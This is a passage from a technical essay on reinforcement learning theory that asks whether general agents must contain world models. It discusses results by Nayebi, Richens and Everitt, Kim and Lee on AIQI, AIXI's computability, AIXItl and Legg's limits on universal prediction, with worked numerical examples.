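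This result rules out forgetting, but an agent could satisfy it by keeping a complete recording of the past, like the gardener's recording of the whole forecast. The tests are also forecasting tasks by design. Nayebi argues that separating the bet from the actions loses no generality, because any agent could silently commit to a bet before acting. That seems right, but it doesn't show that an ordinary job contains many decisions that depend on such bets.

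### What even perfect bets leave open

Nayebi also proves that yes-or-no bets do not in general reveal the predictive state, even if the agent is perfect. For example, suppose a lamp behind a closed door is either green forever or red forever, and the agent believes it is green with probability 0.6. The best bet on any event in the future observations is "yes" if the event includes the outcome "green every time", and "no" otherwise. An agent that put the probability at 0.9 would place the same bets.

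In the slippery corridor, the investigator could avoid this problem by asking about a series of 20 tries at the same transition, but the lamp allows only one try because the first look fixes its colour.

His solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance serves the same purpose as varying $k$ in the corridor. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent that gives green a probability of 0.6 prefers betting on green to the six lotteries with the lowest chances, so the investigator estimates 6/10. An agent that gives green a probability of 0.9 prefers the bet to nine of them. The error for a perfect agent is at most 0.05. With $K$ lotteries and an average failure rate of $\bar\delta$, the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$,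 so with ten lotteries even a failure rate of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.15.

Another of Nayebi's negative results concerns counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, two boxes might each have a switch, a lamp and a hidden coin that the box tosses afresh every time. In the first box, the lamp lights if the coin lands heads, and the switch does nothing. In the second, the lamp lights on heads if the switch is down and on tails if it is up. If the lamp comes on with the switch down, it would also have come on with the switch up in the first box, but not in the second.

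Yet both lamps light half the time, whatever the position of the switch, so any given policy is as likely to reach a goal in one box as in the other. Even a perfect agent need not know which box it has, so nobody can tell from its choices which box it is. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, puts the effects of actions on the second level of a hierarchy and counterfactuals on the third. The transition probabilities recovered from an agent belong to the second level.

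### Remembering which world this is

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) replace the bets with ordinary goals in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Their agent might be in any of several environments and isn't told which. They prove that if two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that is nearly optimal in both must have different memories there in each.

Suppose every good agent passes through a fork where the correct turn is "up" in one environment and "down" in the other, and a wrong turn lowers the value by 0.5. An agent within 0.05 of the optimum in both environments can take the wrong turn at most 10% of the time in each, so it goes up at least 90% of the time in the first and at most 10% in the second. The fork looks the same in both, so only memory can account for the difference. The agent's distributions over memory states at the fork in the two environments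 must therefore differ by at least 0.8 in total variation distance.

Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid with a corridor leading to a fork. In half the cases, the controls for up and down are swapped. The agents were neural networks trained by Q-learning, with eight training runs for each design. The researchers then tried to read from each network's internal state at the fork whether the controls were swapped. They also trained a second network to predict the next cell from that state and the action.

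| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy in reading the controls, later visits | Error in predicting the next cell (error without using the state) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Window of three steps, with actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent memory of states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |

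A memoryless agent that was told whether the controls were swapped succeeded every time. The agent with neither memory nor this information scored below the 0.5 it could have achieved by guessing, because it often failed to leave the fork before time ran out.

On their first visit to the fork, even the agents with memory had no information about the controls, because nothing in the corridor revealed them. They had to try one arm and come back if it was wrong. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to them, since it compares an agent with one that acts from the start as if it knew the environment. The later visits still clearly show the predicted separation. The link between performance and a model is weaker. The agent with the three-step window succeeded most often, but its internal state improved the prediction of the next cell less than either recurrent memory did.

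Yamin and colleagues also prove that transition probabilities can be decoded from an agent's memory if that memory is enough to predict the values of certain extra goals. But each goal's value is an average over the possible next states, so the assumption is already close to the conclusion.

### When something else changes the world

The agents in ForkWorld could find out by experimenting whether the controls were swapped. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that are given a description of a change in their environment and must make a good decision without further learning.

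They prove that such an agent's policy contains a causal model, which consists of a diagram showing which variables directly influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The model can be used to predict the effects of an intervention, which is a change made to a variable from outside the system.

Suppose that 30% of the patients on a hospital ward have an infection, and that 80% of those with the infection and 10% of the others have a fever. A doctor should treat a patient if the chance of infection is above 20%. Among patients without a fever, the chance is

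$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = 0.087$$

so she doesn't treat them. She then moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that suppresses fever. A doctor who knows that infections cause fevers will realise that a normal temperature no longer means anything, put the chance at 30% and treat everyone. A doctor who believed that fevers cause infections would expect the drug to prevent them. He would put the chance at 8.7% and treat nobody.

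On the first ward, these two doctors agree about every probability, so they make equally good decisions whatever goal we set them, such as guessing who is infected, guessing who has a fever or minimising the cost of treatment. Only the drug makes their decisions differ. Robustness to changes in the environment therefore requires more than the pursuit of many goals in a fixed one. A doctor who could give the drug herself, and whose goals tested its effects, would need to know what it does. But the theorem about many goals covers only the effects of the agent's own actions, and as Nayebi notes, transition probabilities do not in general show how different parts of the same state influence each other.

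An investigator can recover the causal model by varying the intervention and watching for a change in the decision. To find the first doctor's estimate of 30%, he tells her that a cure has also worked on a random share $q$ of the patients on the new ward. Her estimate of the chance of infection becomes $0.3(1-q)$, which falls below 20% when $q$ passes one third. If he knows that her threshold is 20% and sees her stop treating at that point, he can calculate her original estimate as $0.2/(1-\tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.3$. Here he changes the environment and keeps the goal fixed, the reverse of what he did in the corridor.

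Richens and Everitt prove that this approach recovers every variable that influences the agent's success, including hidden ones, in all but a negligible set of finely balanced cases. If the agent is imperfect, the error grows in proportion to its shortfall when the shortfall is small, though the investigator may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions for any goal that depends on the modelled variables. An agent that is robust in pursuing a single goal therefore has the information it would need to pursue any other goal that depends on those variables.

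The theorem's conditions are strict. The agent must cope with every intervention on every relevant variable, one at a time and in random mixtures. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can relearn after each change. It also requires that the agent's decision not affect the variables that determine its success, which suits diagnosis but excludes most of reinforcement learning. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this last restriction in 2025, extending the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

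### An agent must track only what its tasks test

The other extreme is an agent with one reward function in one environment. The previous section gave the information in its policy as $|S|\log_2|A|$ bits. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove this by a symmetry argument. With three cells and two moves, there are eight possible policies. If "right" is the best move in B, swapping the effects of the two moves there makes "left" the best move and changes nothing else. Swaps like this turn the set of environments where one policy is best into the set where any other policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an eighth of all environments, which gives the three bits.

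The argument works only if the investigator has no prior idea which move does what. An investigator who already expected "right" to lead right would learn less from seeing the runner go that way. No investigator could learn more than three bits, because there are only eight possible policies. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals.

Most useful agents are between these extremes. For example, an agent that achieves only a limited set of results must encode a partial model but not necessarily a full one. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, the partial model covers affordances, which are actions that reliably have their intended result in a given state. Picking up a block is an affordance when a robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. In the paper's experiments with tabletop tasks, planning with a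 partial model earned more reward than planning with a full one because the robot had fewer options to search.

Leaving information out can therefore make a model better. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that the best internal state is the one that suits the task, even if another preserves more information. He adds that a state can be good enough to predict future observations and still lack a distinction that matters for reward. It is also common for a state to contain what matters for reward but not enough to predict observations. For example, the game-playing program MuZero keeps what it needs to choose moves without reconstructing the picture on the screen.

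Nayebi also concludes that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither keeps any distinction that those tests don't require, their memories must match except for the labels. Under different tests, their memories could differ completely. For example, a runner that had to bet on the exit would need to remember the lever, while one that only had to get from A to C could forget it immediately.

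## How can a model-free agent be optimal if general agents contain models?

What an agent must know about its environment depends on the tasks it is tested on, and Kim and Lee test their agent very differently from Richens and colleagues.

| | AIQI | The agent with many goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it pursues | One reward | Every goal up to some depth |
| Where it acts | Any environment for which its return-predictors have a grain of truth | A finite, fully observed environment without traps |
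| What the theorem judges | A learner, in the limit | A fixed policy, from the first step |
| "Nearly optimal" | Discounted value within ε of the best | Chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best |
| Conclusion | It needs no explicit model | Its policy contains a recoverable model |

The two theorems would contradict each other only if some agent met the conditions of both and had no recoverable model. Kim and Lee don't claim to have found such an agent. They show that AIQI works without a component that predicts percepts. This is compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which is about what an outsider can compute from the agent's choices. That theorem also doesn't normally apply to AIQI, because AIQI doesn't accept goals.

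Richens and colleagues draw one conclusion that sounds incompatible with AIQI, under the heading "No model-free path to general agents". They argue that an agent can't be trained to generalise to long-horizon tasks without learning a world model, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning one. That seems right for agents with many goals, since they have to acquire the information somehow. But that doesn't mean a designer has to build in a component for it, and an agent with one reward may never need the information.

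### Same rewards, different pictures

An agent faces two levers and a screen. The left lever always gives a reward of 1, and the right lever always gives 0. In one environment, the screen shows a cat after a left pull and a dog after a right pull. In the other, the pictures are swapped.

If AIXI started with a weight of one half on each environment, it would identify its environment from the first picture. AIQI receives the picture too, but it changes the weights of its return-predictors only when a return comes in. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 1 after a left pull and 0.9 after a right pull (if the agent pulls left from then on), whichever picture appears. A return-predictor that ignored the screen would be right in both environments, and one that always predicted the wrong animal would lose no weight if its return predictions were still correct.

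AIQI could even succeed here with a single return-predictor that gives the correct distribution of returns after each lever without using the pictures. An agent acting on it would pull left except when exploring. The predictor is correct for this policy, so the grain-of-truth condition holds in both environments.

AIQI's policy doesn't reveal the pictures either, because it is "pull left" in both cases. If the agent also had to pursue the goal "make the screen show a cat", it would need to pull left in one environment and right in the other, so an investigator could tell from its policy which environment it was in. A single reward could have the same effect if it depended on the pictures. For example, if a cat on the first screen meant that the right lever would give extra reward a thousand steps later, AIQI would have to use the picture to predict its returns.

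Choosing well can require less information than predicting returns. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the right lever with probability 0.4. An optimal agent only needs to encode that the left lever is better, and it would act the same way if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1.

AIQI learns more than it needs in this case. Ignoring exploration and rounding, its estimates approach 0.6 for the left lever and $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.58$ for the right one. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the estimates would approach 0.9 and 0.82. An investigator who could read the first pair of estimates could calculate the right lever's probability as $(0.58 - 0.9 \times 0.6)/0.1 = 0.4$. AIQI's estimates therefore contain information about the environment that its policy doesn't.

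### When the screen shows the goal

A small change to the environment can make AIQI's estimates contain a complete model. The following argument is in neither paper, but it relies only on the Bellman equation.

Put the runner back in the slippery corridor with the trapdoor, and add a screen that shows a goal chosen at random at every step: A, B, C, the exit, or a blank. The runner gets a reward of 1 if its next move takes it to the place shown, and 0 otherwise. A blank never pays. The screen is part of the percept, so AIQI can act in this environment without any change to its design. For an optimal runner in cell $s$ that sees goal $g$, the value of action $a$ is

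$$Q(s,g,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(g \mid s,a) + \gamma F(s,a)$$

Here $F(s,a)$ is the expected value from the next step onwards. It depends on where the runner is likely to land but not on $g$, because the screen will show a new goal by then. When the screen is blank, the first term is zero. Subtracting the blank-screen value therefore gives

$$P(g \mid s,a) = \frac{Q(s,g,a) - Q(s,\text{blank},a)}{1-\gamma}$$

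Suppose that later rewards add 0.24 to the value of moving right from B. That move is then worth 0.275 when the screen shows C, 0.305 when it shows B, and 0.24 when it shows A, the exit or a blank. Subtracting 0.24 and dividing by 0.1 gives the transition probabilities, which are 0.35 for C, 0.65 for B, and 0 for A and the exit. So a value function over enough goals is a model, even though every number in it is a predicted return.

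AIQI's estimates are only approximately right, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ magnifies the errors. If AIQI's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the recovered probabilities can eventually be wrong by about $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Recovering them to within 0.05 when $\gamma = 0.9$ would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.005.

The runner's choices would reveal much less than its value estimates, because its move for a one-step goal shows only which of two numbers is larger. An investigator who can read the estimates can recover the numbers without using longer goals or lotteries. Nayebi counts any internal mechanism that can determine the probabilities of future observations as a predictive world model, so by that standard the runner has one.

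But having the information doesn't make the runner good at every goal. If moving right from C also works 35% of the time, an outsider could multiply the recovered probabilities to find that two moves right from B lead to the exit with probability 0.12. The runner has had no reason to learn an estimate for this two-step goal, because the screen never shows it. It would need a planner to make full use of its estimates.

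### Goals that don't come back

AIQI's guarantee applies only in the limit, so it covers goals and situations that keep arising. If the screen has a one-in-a-million chance of showing the exit at every step, AIQI's estimates for that goal will eventually become accurate, for the same reason that its estimates for rare actions become accurate.

Suppose instead that the exit appears with probability $1/t^2$ at step $t$. The runner will then see this goal fewer than two times on average in its life ($1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots \approx 1.64$), so its estimates for the goal may stay wrong forever. Its estimates may also stay wrong for a place that it visits a few times and can never reach again.

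If the screen showed a goal it had never shown before at every step, and the grain-of-truth condition still held, AIQI would have to act nearly optimally on all but finitely many of these goals. Nobody could predict which ones it would get wrong, and Richens and colleagues' condition doesn't allow any such exceptions.

AIQI could in principle come to meet a condition like theirs. Suppose the screen showed the investigator's bets on the number of successes in 20 tries, and the runner received a reward of 1 for winning. If AIQI learned to place all these bets well, its policy would contain a recoverable model even though it had no explicit one. (AIQI sometimes acts at random, but Cifuentes's version of the theorem allows for that.)

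Its guarantee may not require it to learn them, because the two theorems measure success differently. If a bet takes 100 steps to settle and $\gamma = 0.999$, winning adds $0.001 \times 0.999^{100} \approx 0.0009$ to the return. At $k = 6$, the better bet wins with probability 0.583 and the worse one with probability 0.417, so choosing the worse bet lowers the expected return by about 0.00015. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would therefore allow this mistake, even though the mistake gives the runner a 28% failure rate on that goal.

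### How many values make a model?

The idea that values can represent knowledge of the world is older than either theorem. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) proposed general value functions, which predict the total of any signal, not just the agent's reward, under any policy until a chosen stopping condition is met. For example, if the signal is 1 per time step, the policy is "drive forward" and the stopping condition is a high reading on a robot's front sensor, the value is the time left before the robot reaches an obstacle.

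Their robot learned to make this prediction accurately. In another experiment, it learned to predict how long it would take to stop spinning on carpet, then corrected its predictions when the researchers suspended it in the air and then again when they put it on a wooden floor.

A transition probability is also a general value function, in which the prediction ends after one step and the signal is 1 if the runner is in C and 0 if it isn't. The ordinary return is another, with the agent's own reward as the signal. I don't think there is a sharp line between predicting values and predicting states, since both can be written as general value functions. Sutton and colleagues left it to future work to use these predictions as models for planning.

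Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, worked out how many goals an investigator needs to recover a full model from values. In their setting the goal can stay the same throughout, unlike on the runner's screen. With returns scaled as before, the Bellman equation for goal $g$ is

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

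An investigator who knows the rewards, the policies and the values can treat the transition probabilities as unknowns. For each state and action, each goal gives one equation and each possible next state adds one unknown. Letcher and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many goals as states, the equations have a unique solution for almost every choice of rewards.

A single reward is not enough in general. For any number of states from four upwards, there are environments in which no single reward determines the transition probabilities, even if the investigator knows the values of every policy at every discount factor. If every move has only one possible result, almost any single reward is enough. The investigator then only has to find which next state matches each value, and this fails only if two states match equally well, like the two cells equally far from the exit in the earlier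 maze.

Local knowledge also reduces the number of goals. If a move can have at most $N$ results and the investigator knows which ones they are, $N-1$ suitably varied goals are enough. Take the slippery corridor with its original reward for reaching the exit, and let every move right succeed with probability 0.35. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 0.0843 in C and 0.0640 in B. Moving right from B leads either to C, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.0843 = 0.0759$ after discounting, or back to B, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.0640 = 0.0576$. The move itself is worth 0.0640, so the probability of reaching C must be

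$$\frac{0.0640 - 0.0576}{0.0759 - 0.0576} = 0.35$$

The policy for this reward, "right, right, right", contained no information about the slipping. In the example with the levers, even the values can't reveal the pictures. The future is worth the same after a cat as after a dog, so the denominator of the corresponding fraction would be zero.

An agent that plans can benefit from leaving such details out of its model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they give the same results in the Bellman equation for a chosen set of policies and functions. Each function assigns a number to every state, as a value function does. For the agent at the levers, a model without the screen would be value equivalent to the true one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that classical methods learn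 a model without considering how the agent will use it, so they may devote effort to irrelevant aspects of the environment.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. The corridor has four places and two moves, so its transition function has 24 numbers that can vary independently. If the rewards are known and the policies are "always left" and "always right", then with two independent functions the equivalent models can vary in at most 16 independent ways. With three functions the limit is 8, and with four only the true model remains. A model can therefore contain many errors and still serve one narrow task, but it must be entirely correct to serve enough tasks.

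### Does AIQI hide a model?

AIQI might contain a model even when its task doesn't require one. Some of the return-predictors in its universal class simulate an environment and AIQI acting in it, then add up the rewards. If one of them gained nearly all the weight, AIQI would work much like Self-AIXI, with the environment model hidden inside its return-predictor.

A model-free agent could easily end up predicting returns by simulating its environment. In chess, a program that contains the rules and plays games forward is far shorter than a list of the expected returns from every position, so a prior that favours short programs would probably give the simulation more weight.

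One can therefore argue that "model-free" describes only AIQI's output. To be nearly optimal in every computable environment, AIQI needs a class of return-predictors rich enough to capture the consequences of acting in any such environment. On this view, the universal return-predictor plays the same role as the mixture environment in AIXI, so AIQI still contains a model.

But AIQI doesn't need a simulation to meet the grain-of-truth condition, as the single return-predictor for the levers shows. Bayes' rule also favours return-predictors only for predicting returns, not for simulating the world correctly. A return-predictor is a mathematical function, and one program might compute it by simulating an environment while another looks up the answer. AIQI's definition doesn't specify which program to use. Kim and Lee's computable version uses context trees, which predict a return from the returns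 that followed similar recent sequences, without simulating anything.

Kim and Lee classify agents by what they learn to predict and use, so they count Self-AIXI as model-based and AIQI as model-free. This matches ordinary usage, in which Q-learning with a neural network is called model-free even if the network turns out to plan internally. They conclude only that asymptotic optimality "does not require an explicit world model".

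The label "model-free" seems to fairly describe AIQI's design, but it would be misleading as a description of the information AIQI contains. Even if return-predictors that simulate an environment were banned, a universal agent would still contain a model in some sense, because when the screen shows the runner's goals, the transition probabilities follow from any correct set of expected returns, however the agent calculates them.

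## What does a general agent cost in data, computation and size?

Kim and Lee's theorem assumes that AIQI has unlimited experience and an imaginary oracle. Even if an agent can manage without an explicit model under those conditions, it might do much worse without one when experience, computing time or memory is scarce.

### How much experience does an agent need?

In environments small enough for the agent to keep a table with a row for every state, model-free methods learn almost as fast as model-based ones. Delayed Q-learning was an early example in 2006, and later methods narrowed the gap. By 2019, the best bounds for the two kinds of method differed only by a factor polynomial in the horizon (Dong, Luo and Ma, *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*), and the main remaining difference was memory.

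When the state has many variables, model-based learners need less data than model-free ones such as Q-learning. Tu and Recht proved in 2018 that for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard problem in control engineering, this gap grows in proportion to the number of state variables. Dong and colleagues attribute it mostly to the amount of feedback. If the state consists of twelve numbers, a model-based learner gets twelve numbers to compare with its predictions at each step, while Q-learning gets only one.

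AIQI gets even less feedback. With the earlier settings ($\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$), it has 104 predictors, and each receives one return every 104 steps. After a million steps, each predictor has learned from about 9,600 returns, whereas AIXI would have updated its mixture on a million percepts.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that the gap can also be exponential. Their construction is essentially a combination lock with a display. For example, the code might have 40 binary digits, with a reward of 1 if the agent enters the whole code correctly and 0 otherwise. After each attempt, the display shows the digits the agent entered, with a 2 in place of every wrong one.

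A model-based learner that knows how such locks work, but not the code, opens the lock on its second attempt. On the first attempt, it enters 40 arbitrary digits and sees which of them turned into a 2. It then changes those digits.

The model-free learner in the theorem starts with a list of candidate value functions, one for each possible code. It receives no information about the display except the values these functions assign to it. They all assign 0 to any display that contains a 2, whether one digit is wrong or all of them are. The learner can therefore tell only that the attempt failed, and has to try one code after another. With about 1.1 trillion codes, this takes about 550 billion attempts on average.

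Sun and colleagues prove that a cleverer model-free method would not help by imagining a second lock, whose display turns *every* digit into a 2 after any mistake. A model-free learner cannot tell the two locks apart. No learner can do better than guessing on the second lock, so a model-free learner cannot do better on the first.

This argument for models is fair, but it depends heavily on what "model-free" means. Sun and colleagues define a model-free learner as one that has access to states only through its candidate functions, and they point out that a richer set of functions could reveal the display and avoid the problem. In a small environment where the candidates include every possible table of action values, a learner restricted in this way loses no information about the state.

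AIQI's return-predictors can read every digit on the display, so AIQI isn't restricted in this way. One of them might predict a high return for entering the last code with the marked digits changed. Until the lock opens for the first time, the returns are all 0, so Bayes' rule gives this return-predictor no advantage over one that always predicts 0. But this return-predictor is probably a shorter program than one that contains a particular 40-digit code, so AIQI may try the corrected code early, though Kim and Lee's theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

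The model-based learner's class of models also contained the true one, an advantage it might not have in practice. This is a stronger assumption than having the right value function on a list. If the display also showed live pictures of a busy street, a complete model would have to predict the traffic, but the value function would not have to depend on it.

### Simple worlds with complicated values

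Even with unlimited data, an agent has to store what it learns. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the rules of the environment are very simple but the best policy is extremely complicated.

The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. The action "shift" moves every digit one place to the left and drops the digit that crosses the binary point. The action "shift and add" does the same and then adds 1 in the $H$-th place, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to consider. The reward is the first digit of the current state, minus a small penalty if the agent chooses "shift and add".

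Let $\gamma = 0.75$, so $H = 4$, and take the state 0.10110. Shifting gives 0.0110, and adding 1 in the fourth place gives 0.0111. The new 1 reaches the front four steps after the action, when it is worth $0.75^4 = 0.316$. This is more than the fee of 0.211, so adding is worthwhile. In the state 0.10111, the agent should only shift, because the digit that moves into fourth place is already a 1, and adding would turn it into a 0 and carry.

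The best policy is therefore to add exactly when the fifth digit is 0. As the state increases from 0 to 1, the fifth digit alternates, so the policy has 32 pieces. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy depends on the 101st digit and has $2^{101}$ pieces, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. The rule for how the state changes never needs more than three straight lines for each action.

Accepting an approximately optimal policy doesn't reduce the required size much. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces exponential in $H$. A neural network with a fixed number of layers would need exponentially many neurons to represent such a policy. The same holds for a network that represents action values.

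Planning avoids the problem because the agent works out each action when it needs it. If it looks $k$ steps ahead with the model and then uses a stored value function, its policy can have about $2^k$ times as many pieces as the value function. Having a model during training isn't enough. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, model-free methods failed to reach the best reward even with plenty of data, and so did methods that used a learned model only to train a policy network. They also found complicated value functions in a fair share of randomly generated environments, and that adding a short planning step improved results on standard simulated robots.

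However, the number of linear pieces is only one measure of complexity. "Add if digit $H+1$ is 0" is a very short program, and the theorem doesn't rule out a compact network with many layers. A universal agent measures complexity by program length. For a computable environment, a program that contains the rules and plans with them can calculate the optimal values to any accuracy, and the planning part has the same length for every environment. The shortest program for the values is therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one for the rules. However, a short return-predictor can still take an enormous time to run.

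### How far is AIXI from being computable?

AIXI has no such program, because no computer can calculate its actions. Some incomputable functions, including at least one reflective oracle, are still *limit-computable*, which means that a program's guesses converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell when they are close. For example, no program can always decide whether another program will stop. But a program can guess "no", run the other program, and change its guess to "yes" if that program stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, although we may never know that a "no" is final.

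Leike and Hutter argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise ordinary computers could not approximate it. They also worked out upper limits on how hard it is to compute several versions of AIXI, which this table lists. "One level higher" means limit-computable with the help of an oracle that identifies which programs stop, and "two levels higher" requires a stronger oracle.

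| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows its computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | One level higher | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | Two levels higher | One level higher |
| AIXI with discounting, revised definition | One level higher | Limit-computable |

The first row shows that the main obstacle is learning rather than planning. AIXI is incomputable because it has to learn with a universal prior. If the environment is computable and the agent already knows it, a program can find a nearly optimal action by looking far enough ahead.

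Allowing a small error $\varepsilon$ always lowers the difficulty by one level because the agent no longer has to recognise ties. It can stop calculating once it finds an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The last two rows differ because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, and the original definition of value counts only futures that go on for ever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then rewards of 0 for ever. Under the original definition, an agent that knew this would choose the second action. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent would choose the first. The revised value is also easier to calculate, because the agent no longer has to work out which futures never end.

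Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI is incomputable whatever universal computer defines its prior. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment could run a copy of it, give a reward of 0 while the agent matched the copy, and give 1 at every step after the first difference. AIXI would always match its copy, so it would receive only 0s and learn to expect a return close to 0. But this environment starts with some prior weight $w$ and never loses weight, because its predictions are always correct, so AIXI would always value a deviation at $w$ or more. It would eventually deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

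Removing the model doesn't help, because for any computable agent, some computable environment can outguess it in this way. Acting at random helps only a little. With two actions, the environment can reward whichever one the agent is less likely to take, so the agent earns about half the possible reward at best. A limit-computable agent is the best one can hope for, and Leike describes a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

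### AIXItl

Hutter's own answer to the problem was AIXItl, an agent that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs at most $l$ bits long that take at most $t$ units of time per step, and it is named after these two limits.

Each of these programs proposes an action and estimates its total future reward. AIXItl runs all of them and takes the action with the highest estimate. A bad program could win by overestimating its reward, so AIXItl accepts a program only if there is a mathematical proof, at most $l_P$ bits long, that its estimates never exceed the reward its policy would get on average in the mixture $\xi$.

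To find these proofs, AIXItl writes out every string of $l_P$ bits before its first action and checks whether it is a valid proof. The costs are on the order of

$$l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P} \text{ once, at the start, and } 2^l \cdot t \text{ at every step}$$

If programs can be up to 100 bits long, AIXItl has to run up to $10^{30}$ of them at each step. The proofs have to be longer than the programs they are about, and checking all proofs of up to $l_P = 1{,}000$ bits takes about $10^{307}$ operations.

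AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits, if we measure programs by the reward they can be proved to get. Hutter acknowledges that this leaves out programs that act well but whose actions cannot be justified by a short enough proof. He also notes that a program may have to continue a strategy that another program began, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

When it acts, AIXItl compares predicted returns, much as AIQI does. But it relies on a program because of a proof about $\xi$, whereas AIQI relies on a return-predictor because it predicted past returns correctly. The proofs use the model of the environment, so AIXItl doesn't have to search through future percepts itself.

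### Predicting returns against planning

AIXI's search takes a lot of computation even if its predictions take none. With 2 actions and 10 possible percepts, it would have to consider all ten trillion or so possible histories of length ten before each action. AIQI, with returns rounded to 1,000 levels, needs only 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of action and level, however long the horizon is.

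Kim and Lee tested whether this matters in practice by comparing two computable approximations. Both predict with context tree weighting (CTW), a fast method that averages over many possible context lengths. In MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues introduced in 2011, CTW predicts percepts, and the agent plans by simulating a limited number of random futures. In AIQI-CTW, CTW predicts returns, and the agent does not plan.

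The experiments used three small games, with eight runs per agent on each game. In the first, rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random. The second was Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. In the third, the agent had to find a goal on a 4-by-4 grid.

AIQI-CTW earned more reward than the planner, MC-AIXI-CTW, for the same running time in all three games. It was faster because it did less calculation for each move. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW simulated 200 futures of 4 steps each before every move, or 800 steps in total, while AIQI-CTW calculated 27 probabilities, one for each combination of its 3 actions and 9 levels of return. Kim and Lee add that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation, as Veness and colleagues had found.

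Other settings make the comparison harder to interpret:

| Setting | AIQI-CTW | MC-AIXI-CTW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total steps | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Learning period, in steps | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Simulated futures per move on the grid | None | 40, fewer than in 2011 |
| Decay of exploration per step in rock-paper-scissors | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

The model-free agent had ten times as many steps, so its success doesn't show that it learns from less experience. Kim and Lee shortened the planner's runs and reduced its simulations on the grid to keep the running time manageable. The decay in random moves, shown in the last row, may matter too. In rock-paper-scissors, both agents started by choosing almost all their moves at random. If the decay applies at every step, the planner would still have chosen 95% of its moves at random at the end of its learning period. AIQI-CTW would have dropped to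 61% after the same number of steps and to 1% after about 46,000.

AIQI-CTW also departs from the theory. Its period $N$ equals its horizon $H$, although the optimality proof needs a longer period, and a context tree cannot represent every computable predictor of returns. The experiment is good evidence that predicting returns takes less computing time per move than planning, but weak evidence about which approach would perform better in a larger environment or with equal experience.

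### A powerful predictor cannot be simple

A computable agent cannot do well in every environment, but it might do well in every reasonably simple one. Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short, elegant program can do this, at least for predicting sequences.

In his setting, a predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every computable sequence has a predictor that learns it, and a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For instance, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning.

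But for every predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always repeat the last digit. The sequence starts with 1, so the predictor next guesses 1, and the second digit is 0. Continuing this way gives 101010..., which is a very simple sequence.

The program that writes such a sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its output. The sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits $c$ more complex than the predictor $p$. If $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than $n$, and so

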